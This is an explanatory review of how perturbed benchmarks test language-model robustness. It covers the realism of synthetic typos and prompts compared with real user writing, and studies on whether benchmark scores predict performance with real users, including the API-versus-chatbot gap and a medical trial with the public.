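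One rejected statement said that three of a basketball player's baskets had later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which clearly could change the total. But the filter may also have removed fair statements that often mislead models. Similarly, in Tang and Qu's grammar items, the pairs an LLM checker flagged were also harder for other models. At least one of the original failures was not caused by ambiguity. The problem asked what Liam should pay *now* and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off. The rerun shows that newer models handle clearly irrelevant statements well, but it can't show how much of the 2024 drop came from ambiguity.

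### Does the test measure the ability it names?

The dispute over GSM-Symbolic is partly about construct validity, which is how far a test score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read.

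One of the eight recommendations in Bean and colleagues' review is to measure only the ability in question. Their example is GSM8K, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning but also requires a model to understand the text and do arithmetic. They suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression and having the scoring program calculate the result. Using this method in GSM-Symbolic could have avoided much of the argument about large numbers.

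A perturbed benchmark is usually presented as a measure of robustness. If it is one, its scores should agree with other tests of robustness and shouldn't depend mainly on something else. The noun deletions fail this check, since OLMo 3 32B retained 70% of its performance on MNLI and 19% on ANLI after the same change. A single score for robustness to missing nouns would mostly reflect the choice of benchmark.

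### What a passed test shows

A model that passes a perturbed benchmark may still fail on changes the tester didn't try. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models at five levels of severity. Their accuracy fell only gently over the first four levels, but the fifth included questions with impossible premises, and every model failed almost all of those. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on unchanged questions to 65% at the fifth level, and the other three scored between 41% and 46%.

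A model can also pass a perturbed test because it was trained on the same kind of change. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained RoBERTa on MNLI text with the nouns removed, and its accuracy on noun-free test items rose from 72.8% to 77.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary text fell by two points, so the training hadn't made it better at inference in general. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 mathematics problems with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two extra conditions.

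A commercial developer may have trained its model with the same public toolkits that testers use. Keeping some test items secret does little to solve this problem, because training can cover a type of change without including those items. A tester who wants to know whether the model is robust to other types of change should also try some that no public toolkit includes.

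## Do synthetic perturbations resemble what users type?

Programs can produce single typos and search queries that people accept as natural. But a realistic test set also needs the right mix of changes, and testers have seldom compared their mix with real prompts. Judging from logs of public conversations, users often write in ways that typo programs don't imitate, such as pasting in a text without saying what to do with it.

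### What has to match

To resemble real prompts, perturbed questions must contain the same kinds of variation, equally often and in the same combinations. Anyone could make the typo in "Which of these metlas is not attracted by a magnet?", but a test set with such a typo in every question would be unrealistic. If people who make these typos also tend to skip capital letters, a realistic set would need some questions with both.

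The same average typo rate can come from typos spread across many questions or concentrated in a few. Suppose users make one typo per 20 words, so 100 ten-word questions contain 50 typos. Fifty questions could have one typo each, or ten could have five each while the other 90 have none. A program that scatters typos evenly will almost never produce the second pattern.

A test can be just as misleading if it combines errors at the wrong rate. If 10% of prompts contain a typo, 10% lack a verb, and the two errors are independent, 1% of prompts will have both. If the same hurried people make both errors, the share could be as high as 10%. Applying one perturbation at a time produces no prompts with both.

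*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) cites research from 1997 in which people writing in a second language made more spelling errors than native speakers, but with a similar mix of types. A program that generates spelling errors in the right mix would still need a different rate for each group.

### Typos from keyboards and from Wikipedia

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program designed to imitate human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps often happen when the two hands get out of step. It can turn "metals" into "metlas", since the left hand types "a" and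 the right hand types "l", but not "thanks" into "thakns", since the right hand types both "n" and "k".

Longer words attract more typos, so MulTypo picks a word *w* of length |*w*| with probability

*P*(*w*) = √|*w*| / Σ √|*w*′|,

where the sum covers all the words in the text. In the magnet question, the chance of picking "attracted" first is 15.5%, and the chance of picking "of" is 7.3%. Within a word, the program favours later letters. It leaves numbers alone, including words such as "three", which makes the errors slightly less realistic but protects the answers.

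Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences with typos, half generated by MulTypo, which uses the keyboard layout, and half by a program that ignored it. In English, participants judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. In the published results, MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where MulTypo averaged 6.0 and the other program 6.6. Using the keyboard layout therefore helps make typos look natural, but participants still judged a third of MulTypo's English sentences unnatural on average. They saw no sentences with genuine typos, so it isn't clear how many of those they would have judged natural.

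The tester chooses what share of words get typos. Zhao and colleagues used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, which would put one, four or seven typos in the magnet question. Their naturalness scores combine all three rates, so text at the 10% rate may look more natural than the averages suggest.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MulTypo at the same rates in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They warn that the typos don't represent natural user writing and call the 70% rate a severe stress test. Members of the team compared 135 altered prompts with the originals and found that both the meaning and the key information survived in 88.3% of prompts at the lowest rate, 76.7% at the middle rate and 63.3% at the highest. People who want an answer are unlikely to type so badly that more than a third of their prompts lose their meaning or key information.

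Another way to get realistic typos is to collect errors that people made. A change taken from text that people wrote or edited is called a natural perturbation. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched Wikipedia's edit history for words that an editor had replaced with a word one character different. Their collection, WikiTypo, contains 9,370 English pairs and between 3,300 and 15,000 pairs in each of five other languages.

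WikiTypo's one-character rule excludes swaps such as "metlas" for "metals", one of MulTypo's four kinds of error, because the standard Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two edits. The rule also lets in differences that may not be typos. In one German example, "hören" ("to hear") becomes "hörten" ("heard"), which could equally be a grammar correction.

Real errors also don't guarantee a realistic test set. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used misspellings from Wikipedia but placed them at random and capped them at a fifth of the words in a sentence, with a maximum of four. The density of errors therefore depended on the testers' settings. In the two benchmarks where they used WikiTypo, between 9% and 15% of the tokens were altered. People may also type differently in a chat window than in an encyclopedia article, where they expect readers to check their work.

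### Errors typical of a group or of one person

A tester can also take the frequencies of errors from real text. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) inserts errors in articles and similar words, prepositions, verbs and spelling. These are among the most common errors in collections of writing by learners of English. When the program alters a verb, it chooses among wrong tense, wrong form and wrong agreement according to how often learners make each error.

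Liu, Yang and colleagues combined learner-style English with typos, which few testers do. They first rewrote prompts with rules that drop articles, simplify sentences or change word order, and then added typos. The rules have settings named after eight first languages, but the researchers caution that the "Arabic" setting, for example, doesn't describe how Arabic speakers write English. Even without typos, only 60.0% to 73.3% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning and key information, depending on the setting.

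The most detailed attempt to imitate real users is *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, for which Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 6,516 product searches in the style of individual Amazon reviewers. All queries for a product contain the same five key terms, so two reviewers' queries differ only in sentence structure and errors.

A program models a reviewer's sentence structure by extracting grammatical patterns, such as a noun with an adjective attached, from their past sentences. It represents each sentence as a point in a 16-dimensional space and records the centre and spread of the reviewer's points. A small language model then writes many candidate queries with the same key terms. For two reviewers of the same product, the program picks one query that falls within only the first reviewer's usual range and another that falls within only the second's.

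To model errors, one program corrects the old reviews and another compares the two versions and labels each difference. If *n*ᵤ(*e*, *r*) is the number of times user *u* made error type *e* in grammatical context *r*, the estimated probability of that type is

*P*ᵤ(*e* | *r*) = *n*ᵤ(*e*, *r*) / Σ *n*ᵤ(*e*′, *r*),

where the sum covers all error types *e*′. Suppose a reviewer has made ten errors in adjectives: six letter swaps, three repeated letters and one wrong key. The probabilities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the program alters a new query, it first tries to repeat a change the reviewer made before in a similar context. If it finds none, it draws from the reviewer's overall mix of errors. It tries to alter at most three words. In one example, "lactose-free" became "lacseto-free".

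This method links a person's errors with their sentence structure, which MulTypo and WikiTypo can't do. But people may write reviews more carefully than searches. The modelling also requires at least 30 sentences by one person about one product, which excludes everyone who writes briefly. For each product, Liang and colleagues chose the two reviewers whose styles differed most, so the set exaggerates the difference between typical users. Because they kept only queries in which the program had made an error, the set can't show how often people make errors.

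| Method | Source of the kinds of change | Density | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | Keyboard layouts and research on typing | Tester's choice, 10% to 70% of words | Typos only |
| WikiTypo | One-character corrections in Wikipedia | Tester's choice, 9% to 15% of tokens in practice | Misspellings only |
| PersonalQuery-Benchmark | One reviewer's past errors and sentences | At most three altered words | One person's errors and sentence structure |

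### Plausible changes and frequent changes

Researchers can ask users which changes are realistic. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 25 kinds of change from earlier papers and their own experience. They showed an example of each to 52 people who had used language models to write code, and asked whether it was natural and might occur in practice. At least half accepted each of 18 kinds, with approval ranging from 50.0% for repeated words and swapped neighbouring words to 96.2% for synonyms. More than 70% rejected random character replacement and three ways of scrambling the letters of a word, although earlier robustness studies had used them. With only 52 participants, a figure of 50% could be off by about 14 points, so another sample could have changed the result for kinds near 50%.

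Of the 52 participants, 45 (86.5%) thought that several kinds of change could occur in one prompt, and the other seven were unsure. Participants suggested 80 different combinations, but only three came up more than five times. These three paired a wrong-key typo with an extra space, a repeated letter or a missing letter.

These answers measure how plausible each kind of perturbation is, not how often it occurs. A programmer can be certain that people sometimes write "to to" without knowing whether it happens in one prompt in 20 or one in 2,000. A tester who weighted all 18 kinds equally would be assuming they are equally common, which nobody in the survey had said.

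A program can also produce unnatural text when it applies a plausible kind of change. When Chen, Li and colleagues read the items their program had generated, they judged only 21.3% of the synonym substitutions natural in one set of programming problems and 41.2% in another, the lowest figure in each set for any kind of change. Synonyms had received the highest approval in the survey, but the participants had seen "find" change to "locate", whereas the program took its synonyms from WordNet, which often lists words that don't fit. The researchers rewrote the unnatural items by hand before testing any models.

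### Synthetic text that experts accept

A language model can write queries that experts find as realistic as human ones when it has good examples to imitate. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) built MAPLE, a set of 2,095 queries for finding machine-learning papers. A language model summarised what reviewers had written about a paper, then wrote queries in the style of five similar human-written ones. Without knowing the source of each query, annotators judged which of two a researcher would be more likely to type into a search box.

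| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE and human-written | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| MAPLE and language model alone | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Human-written and language model alone | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The annotators easily spotted the queries that a model wrote alone, so they could recognise artificial text when the signs were clear. Their agreement was low when they compared MAPLE with human queries (a kappa of 0.24), as one would expect if they saw little difference. Synthetic text can therefore be realistic. But the model imitated a small pool of detailed human queries that Wei and colleagues had selected from two research collections. MAPLE queries are grammatical questions that average about 24 words, so the result doesn't show that a program can imitate people who type three-word queries.

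Comparing items in pairs can also miss differences that appear only across a whole set, because one long message may look human even when a thousand of them don't resemble what a thousand users would write. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had language models play the user in the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when also given a description of the person to play.

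Their error counts show why averages can mislead. Using a grammar checker, Liu, Yun and colleagues found an average error rate of 9.17 for real users, 2.06 for GPT-4o mini, 9.91 for GPT-5.2 without a detailed persona, and 10.77 for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. GPT-5.2's average was closer to that of real users than UserLM's was, but its distribution of error rates was further away. They compared the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one set would have to move to reproduce the other set. The distance from real users was 4.02 for GPT-5.2 and 1.87 for UserLM. UserLM had an advantage, because some of the real conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

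Other comparisons of simulated and real users also find a gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated customers too wordy and uniformly polite. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the rate of real customers.

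### What users type, and how it changes

Many real prompts are not complete questions. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They used language models to label the prompts, then checked and corrected the labels. The table gives their counts of fragments and pasted material as shares of all requests.

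| Feature | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment, such as "to English" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| "Please", thanks or other polite wording | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Task left for the model to infer (share of task requests only) | 37.1% | 52.0% |

More than half the prompts continued an earlier conversation, where a short request such as "Do the same for the rest" makes sense. But the trend also appears in opening prompts, where the share of tasks left for the model to infer rose from 32.4% to 44.6%.

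Perturbed benchmarks rarely contain prompts that leave out the request, because their source items are complete questions that stand alone. A program can delete "of" and "the" to make a question look hurried, but deleting the request would remove information that a reader needs. A user who pastes in a list of metals after a discussion of magnets may get a sensible answer. If a benchmark presented the same list alone, nobody could say which answer is correct, so it would not be a fair test item.

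Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people write less because they have learned that the system can work out what they mean. If so, noise models fitted to old logs would go out of date as language models improve. Fragments and pasted material together rose from 8.2% of requests in the 2023 sample to 16.7% in the 2025 sample, so a program fitted to the earlier sample would produce only about half as many as the later one contains. The number of ChatGPT users also grew greatly between the samples, and the new users may write differently. Either explanation would make the 2023 mix wrong for later users.

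A single average, even an up-to-date one, might not represent all users. A preliminary sample from an online community about ChatGPT and prompt writing showed the opposite pattern to the main study. A noise model based on casual users would therefore make these enthusiasts' prompts too short and vague, while one based on enthusiasts would make other users' prompts too precise.

Logs also show how people change their own prompts. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied requests for stories in WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT. They grouped prompts with similar text and linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt in its group, which gave 24,291 trees of first prompts and their later versions. A language model labelled about 166,000 edits, and people accepted 91% of the labels in a sample of 100.

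About 40% of the edits to story prompts changed the plot and 14% changed the description of a character. Only 15% changed the wording without affecting the content. Most people who edited a prompt wanted a different story, so the model should have responded differently. Although these edits are natural, most can't be used in an invariance test, which assumes that the response should stay the same.

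The 15% probably understates how often people reword a request. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts only if they shared many three-token sequences, so a user who rephrased a whole prompt would not be counted as editing it. The figures also capture little of the variation between users, because two people who want the same story may phrase their first prompts quite differently without editing anything.

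Users often revised several details of a character at once. They seldom changed dialogue and plot in the same revision, but a change of dialogue often led to a change of plot in the next one. Deshmukh and colleagues used their categories to generate new edits, then compared these with 500 real ones by how much each edit changed the prompt and the resulting story. The average distance from the real edits was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when a model made varied small edits without the categories. The comparison covers only the size of the changes, so the generated and real edits might still differ in kind.

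### Who is missing from public logs

WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote and the replies. Deshmukh and colleagues think these users may be more technically skilled than average, and more interested in hiding their identity while making forbidden requests. Sexual or otherwise explicit content appears in 43.5% of the story prompts. A few people also account for much of the material. The researchers inferred which prompts came from the same person, and the most active inferred user produced 5,560 of the 24,291 trees, or 23%.

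The shared conversations that Šekrst and Karlić used have a different bias. People may share a conversation because it went well or was funny, and they have good reason not to share one about an illness or a confidential contract. Neither collection is likely to include many conversations from employees who use a chatbot through their company's own software.

All three log studies narrowed their samples further by keeping only English text. Deshmukh and colleagues also dropped prompts under 20 words, which removed a third of the English prompts in WildChat, including the short requests that a typo could damage most. Liu, Yun and colleagues kept only conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task. They acknowledge that their sources may not reflect how people use chatbots now.

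Better data exist, but companies hold the vast majority and keep them private to protect users and their own competitive position. Some companies publish summary statistics, but outsiders can't check them. A company that runs a chatbot can measure the kinds, density and combinations of errors in its own users' messages. Liu, Yun and colleagues encourage anyone with recent conversations from their own field to use those instead of the public collections.

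## Do scores on perturbed benchmarks predict performance with real users?

Nobody has yet shown that a model's score on a perturbed benchmark predicts how well it serves real users. Researchers would have to measure both for the same models, and the closest studies make only part of that comparison. Some replace artificial changes with edits that people made, others compare generated questions with real ones, and one trial gave chatbots to members of the public. Where researchers could compare an artificial test with real use, the test usually gave the wrong size for the problem, the wrong ranking of the systems, or both.

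### What a prediction would require

Suppose three models lose 2, 4 and 6 points on a perturbed benchmark. A tester then measures how much accuracy each model loses because of the way real users write. The table shows two invented results.

| Model | Drop on the benchmark | Real drop if only the ranking holds | Real drop if only the average holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
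| C | 6 | 3 | 4 |

A buyer who wants the most robust model can use a benchmark that doubles the size of every drop in performance, as long as it ranks the models in the same order as real use does. The size of the drop has to be right for a developer deciding whether typos are worth fixing. Comparing the rankings takes more than a few models, because two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six, but two rankings of six models will match only one time in 720.

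The drop in performance on real users' messages is hard to measure because those messages come without an answer key or a clean version. A tester could have experts correct the spelling and wording of each message without changing its meaning, send the model both versions and have experts grade the replies. This would be expensive, and the tester would need access to private messages.

### Passages that Wikipedia editors changed

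Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk compared artificial and natural errors in their 2018 study of translation systems. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports that Belinkov and Bisk collected misspellings from French and German Wikipedia edits and replaced every word that had a misspelling on their list. Training a system on artificial noise did not protect it from these natural errors.

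Wu and colleagues tested changes that were not limited to single words. They used nine reading comprehension benchmarks, in which a model answers questions about a passage from Wikipedia. They replaced the original passages with versions that Wikipedia editors had changed, taken from each article's history, and left the questions and answer key unchanged. They kept a changed passage only if it still contained all the accepted answers to at least one question.

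These edits lowered scores only slightly on SQuAD. Wu and colleagues tested 16 encoders, which are small models like BERT that mark the answer in the passage instead of writing one. Their F1 scores fell by 0.2% to 1.5% of their original value. When the team counted only questions that the passage could answer, the largest loss was 3.06%. Most of the chat models tested on the same passages lost less than 1.3%, and two of the scores rose slightly. Kostić and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.4 points on SQuAD from forced synonyms, though with different models.

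An edit was more likely to cause a failure if it changed the sentence containing the answer. Wu and colleagues compared 384 cases in which at least one encoder went from right to wrong with 384 in which every encoder stayed right. Among answerable questions, the answer sentence had changed in 65.5% of the failures and 28.5% of the successes. The size of the edit made almost no difference.

Some of the harmful edits added useful information. One editor added several names to a paragraph about business leaders who had attended the University of Chicago. Before the edit, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly named Jon Corzine when asked which chief executive of Goldman Sachs was an alumnus. After it, the model named a former chief operating officer of the bank. A program that appends random sentences is unlikely to add anything so easy to confuse with the answer.

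People could answer most of the questions that the encoders failed. The 384 failures came from 210 pairs of passages. Two annotators answered a question about each changed passage, and a third settled disagreements. They found 86% of the items valid, with a κ of 0.77. The whole test set probably has a higher validity rate, because faulty items are more likely to cause failures.

Wu and colleagues also built two challenge sets from questions that at least one encoder had failed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other, relative losses of 7.8% and 6.2%. They did not use GPT-4o to choose the questions, so newer models apparently share some weaknesses with older ones.

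The challenge sets don't show how often ordinary edits cause failures. For each pair of passages, the selection program labelled as "perturbed" the version on which the encoders did worse, so if an edit helped them, the original passage could enter the set as the perturbed version. Faulty questions could also explain much of the loss. On the larger set, GPT-4o's net loss was 22 of 442 questions. If 14% of the questions were faulty, as in the annotated sample, that would be about 62 questions.

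### When the right answer has to be calculated

Losses were much larger on DROP, a benchmark whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Thirteen open models lost an average of 22.2% of their original score on DROP. They lost 3.9% on a set of yes-or-no questions and between 11% and 13% on three sets that people wrote to fool models.

Wu and colleagues used a filter that checks whether the original answer still appears in the passage. This is reasonable for SQuAD, where the model copies its answer from the text, but it isn't enough for DROP. Suppose a passage reports that a team scored 24 points before half-time and 10 after it, in its 14th match of the season. The question asks how many more points the team scored before half-time than after it, and the answer is 14. If an editor corrects 24 to 21, the answer becomes 11. The passage still contains "14", so the filter keeps the item,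 and a model that correctly answers 11 is marked wrong.

The filter also discards questions whose calculated answers don't appear in the text, so the remaining questions aren't typical of DROP. The set may be small, since several of the losses are close to simple fractions such as 2/9, 1/5 and 2/11. The human check covered only SQuAD items, so until someone reads the DROP items, the 22% loss is weak evidence that real edits damage a model's arithmetic.

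### Training on artificial changes

Wu and colleagues trained encoders on 13 kinds of artificial change, including swapped letters, deleted words and synonyms. Unlike Belinkov and Bisk, they found that this training often helped the encoders handle natural edits, in some cases more than training on natural edits did.

Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the challenge sets contain questions that these same encoders had failed. After training on natural edits, the smallest encoder lost 18% of its F1 score on the changed passages of one set, down from 32%, but its score on the unchanged passages fell from 70.5% to 63.4%.

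The two studies used different tasks, models and natural changes, so both results can be right. Useful training material also isn't necessarily a good test. Training on artificial typos might help every model handle real errors, even if a test built from those typos ranks the models in the wrong order.

### Real misspellings in mathematics problems

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues compared random and human-like noise on the same six open models in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025). They inserted random punctuation into mathematics questions at three strengths. They also replaced words with misspellings from WikiTypo, the collection taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and used typos that a search program had chosen to mislead a model.

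The WikiTypo misspellings lowered average accuracy the most, by about 8%. The typos from the search program lowered it only slightly more than the lightest punctuation did. Asking a model the same question up to 25 times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy, but the gap between clean and noisy questions remained.

Alavi and colleagues suggest that human typos are especially harmful because they alter how the model represents a word. One of their examples suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the typos may obscure the meaning of the problem. The altered text of a problem about a woman who keeps ducks reads "The eats three por breakfast every morning Rand bakes muffins por heir friends". More than 20 of the problem's roughly 50 words changed, some into other real words, such as "She" into "The", and the model concluded that the ducks had eaten the eggs.

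Each misspelling may have come from a real edit, but hardly anyone makes so many at once. The punctuation, by contrast, left every word intact. A tester would have to put equal numbers of real and artificial errors in the same places to find out whether the real ones are harder for models.

### Generated questions and real queries

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and then use a language model to write a reply from the results. Developers often test the search with questions that another model generated from the documents. Two studies compared such questions with real ones on the same systems.

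Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, took 1,000 real queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. The queries had a median length of 5.5 words and usually just named a topic, such as "Human anatomy". For comparison, they used GPT-5.2 to generate queries from the articles and GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each generated query twice, once as keywords and once as a conversational question. The rewrites are style changes like those in a perturbed benchmark.

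The encyclopedia's developers had to decide whether a language model should rework every query before the search. In one such method, HyDE, a model writes an imaginary answer and the system looks for documents that resemble it. HyDE found documents for 86.4% of the real queries, compared with 72.2% for a cheaper search that combined keywords and embeddings. The gap was 14.2 points on the real queries and 32.9 points on the generated keyword queries. Developers who relied on the generated queries would have expected more than twice the real benefit, even though those queries imitated the short style of real ones.

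Hussain and Nielbo report a larger difference, with the language model apparently needed for over 90% of generated queries and 27.8% of real ones. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the cheaper search found nothing. By that measure, the share for the generated keyword queries would be about 40%, so the 90% must come from a different measure or from the other generated queries. The coverage gaps of 14.2 and 32.9 points are a safer comparison.

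The real queries led to a different design, which first tries the search that needs the least computation and calls the language model only if that search returns nothing. Compared with using HyDE for every query, this cut response time by 31.8% and raised an LLM judge's average rating by 0.14 on a five-point scale. Hussain and Nielbo also tried to predict from a query's text whether it would need the language model. Their best classifier achieved only 2.4% of the possible improvement, because the need depends on the encyclopedia's contents as well as on how the user writes.

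In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They generated 1,851 questions from its documents and asked students which questions they had recently needed answered. The 89 students who replied supplied 322 questions, which averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated ones. One student wrote "Timetable?". The table shows how often the right document appeared among the first five results.

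| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, embeddings only | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, embeddings only | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, embeddings and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The slowest method was the best on generated questions but had no advantage on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik conclude that a team relying on generated questions can choose the wrong system. The evidence for a reversed ranking is weak, because the gap between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions. But the fastest method did as well as the slowest in an eighth of the time.

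The scores on students' questions look even weaker beside a simple baseline that returns the five most requested pages for every question. It would also have scored 54.5%, because students asked about a few pages so often. The table also leaves out 157 of the 322 questions, which were ambiguous or needed personal details or live information. The generated questions all had answers in the documents, so they couldn't test whether the chatbot would decline when it should.

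In the Warsaw study, generated questions made every search method look better than it was, but in the Danish study, generated keyword queries made the cheaper search look worse. A developer therefore can't correct for generated queries by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

### The same questions in a chat window

Most testers send questions through an API, while most people use a website or an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the two prompts in each pair within seconds of each other, repeated each pair five times and opened a new chat every time. They also turned off memory and, where possible, web search.

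Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API than on the website. All seven systems did worse on the website overall, although some did better there on particular benchmarks. Answers on the website also varied slightly more from one run to the next. In Brittlebench, a typical word-level change lowered most models' accuracy by an amount similar to the average gap between the API and the website.

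The average rank correlation between API and website scores was 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3 by 1.3 points through the API but trailed it by 3.1 points on the website.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. They added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions that companies put before a user's message, but this barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature had no significant effect either. Companies don't reveal exactly which model answers each request on a website, so part of the gap could come from the website and the API using different models.

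All these questions were unperturbed, so the results don't show whether typos cost more on a website. If moving to the website lowers accuracy by *g*_clean on clean questions and by *g*_pert on perturbed ones, then

drop on the website = drop through the API + *g*_pert − *g*_clean.

If scores are lower on the website than on the benchmark by the same amount for clean and perturbed questions, the drop from clean to perturbed questions will be the same in both places. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between website and benchmark scores only for clean questions.

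### Changed messages from patients

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. The changes included typos, extra spaces, hesitant wording, dramatic wording and a different gender for the patient. They used 61 cancer cases that GPT-4 had generated and 147 posts from an online health forum. Four models, including GPT-4, gave advice on each version.

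The researchers allowed for chance by measuring how often the advice changed when they repeated the original message. Their changes to the message altered the advice on whether to manage the problem at home in another 7.3% of cases on average. Dramatic wording had the largest effect, at 12.9%. Where they had doctors' judgements for comparison, wrong advice to manage at home became about 4 percentage points more common. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so other errors must have become rarer.

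Gourabathina and colleagues also simulated conversations based on 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exam questions, with a language model playing the patient. On average, the perturbations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7.6 points in multi-turn conversations and by 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once. The researchers write that conversation amplifies the problem, but the two drops are practically the same.

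No patients took part in the study. A language model wrote the hesitant and dramatic messages, and the researchers plan to add changes made by people. The results are a reason to test these models with patients, but they can't show how often patients' own wording leads to worse advice.

### A trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of ten medical situations and asked them to decide what kind of care to seek and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a health website.

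The models did well when given the full description directly, but people who used them did badly. The table shows how often an answer included at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participants' final answers | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

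The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a model. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. People in each group that used a model chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A model's score on a condition had little relation to how well people did when they used that model for that condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

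Simulated users also predicted real users' performance poorly. When language models played the participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A ten-point difference between situations in simulated users' scores for choosing care corresponded to a difference of only two to three points in real people's scores. Scores for naming conditions showed no clear relation between the two groups, although ten situations per model are too few to rule out a moderate one.

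The participants were acting out a written description, and people with real symptoms may behave differently. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may give better advice, but Bean and colleagues' results show why better advice alone may not help users much.

### What a single message leaves out

A perturbed medical benchmark would probably have missed most of these failures, because its questions contain everything needed to answer them. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) makes this point about medical question sets in general, which supply the history and test results that a doctor meeting a new patient has to ask for.

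Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. A tester can't easily imitate this with a perturbation, because deleting an important symptom wouldn't preserve the correct answer and the tester would discard the item. A good reply to an incomplete message may also be a follow-up question, which would count as wrong on a benchmark where the correct answer is a diagnosis.

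A benchmark also stops when the model replies, but the user still has to act on the reply. In the trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. Many participants saw a correct suggestion but didn't include it in their answer.

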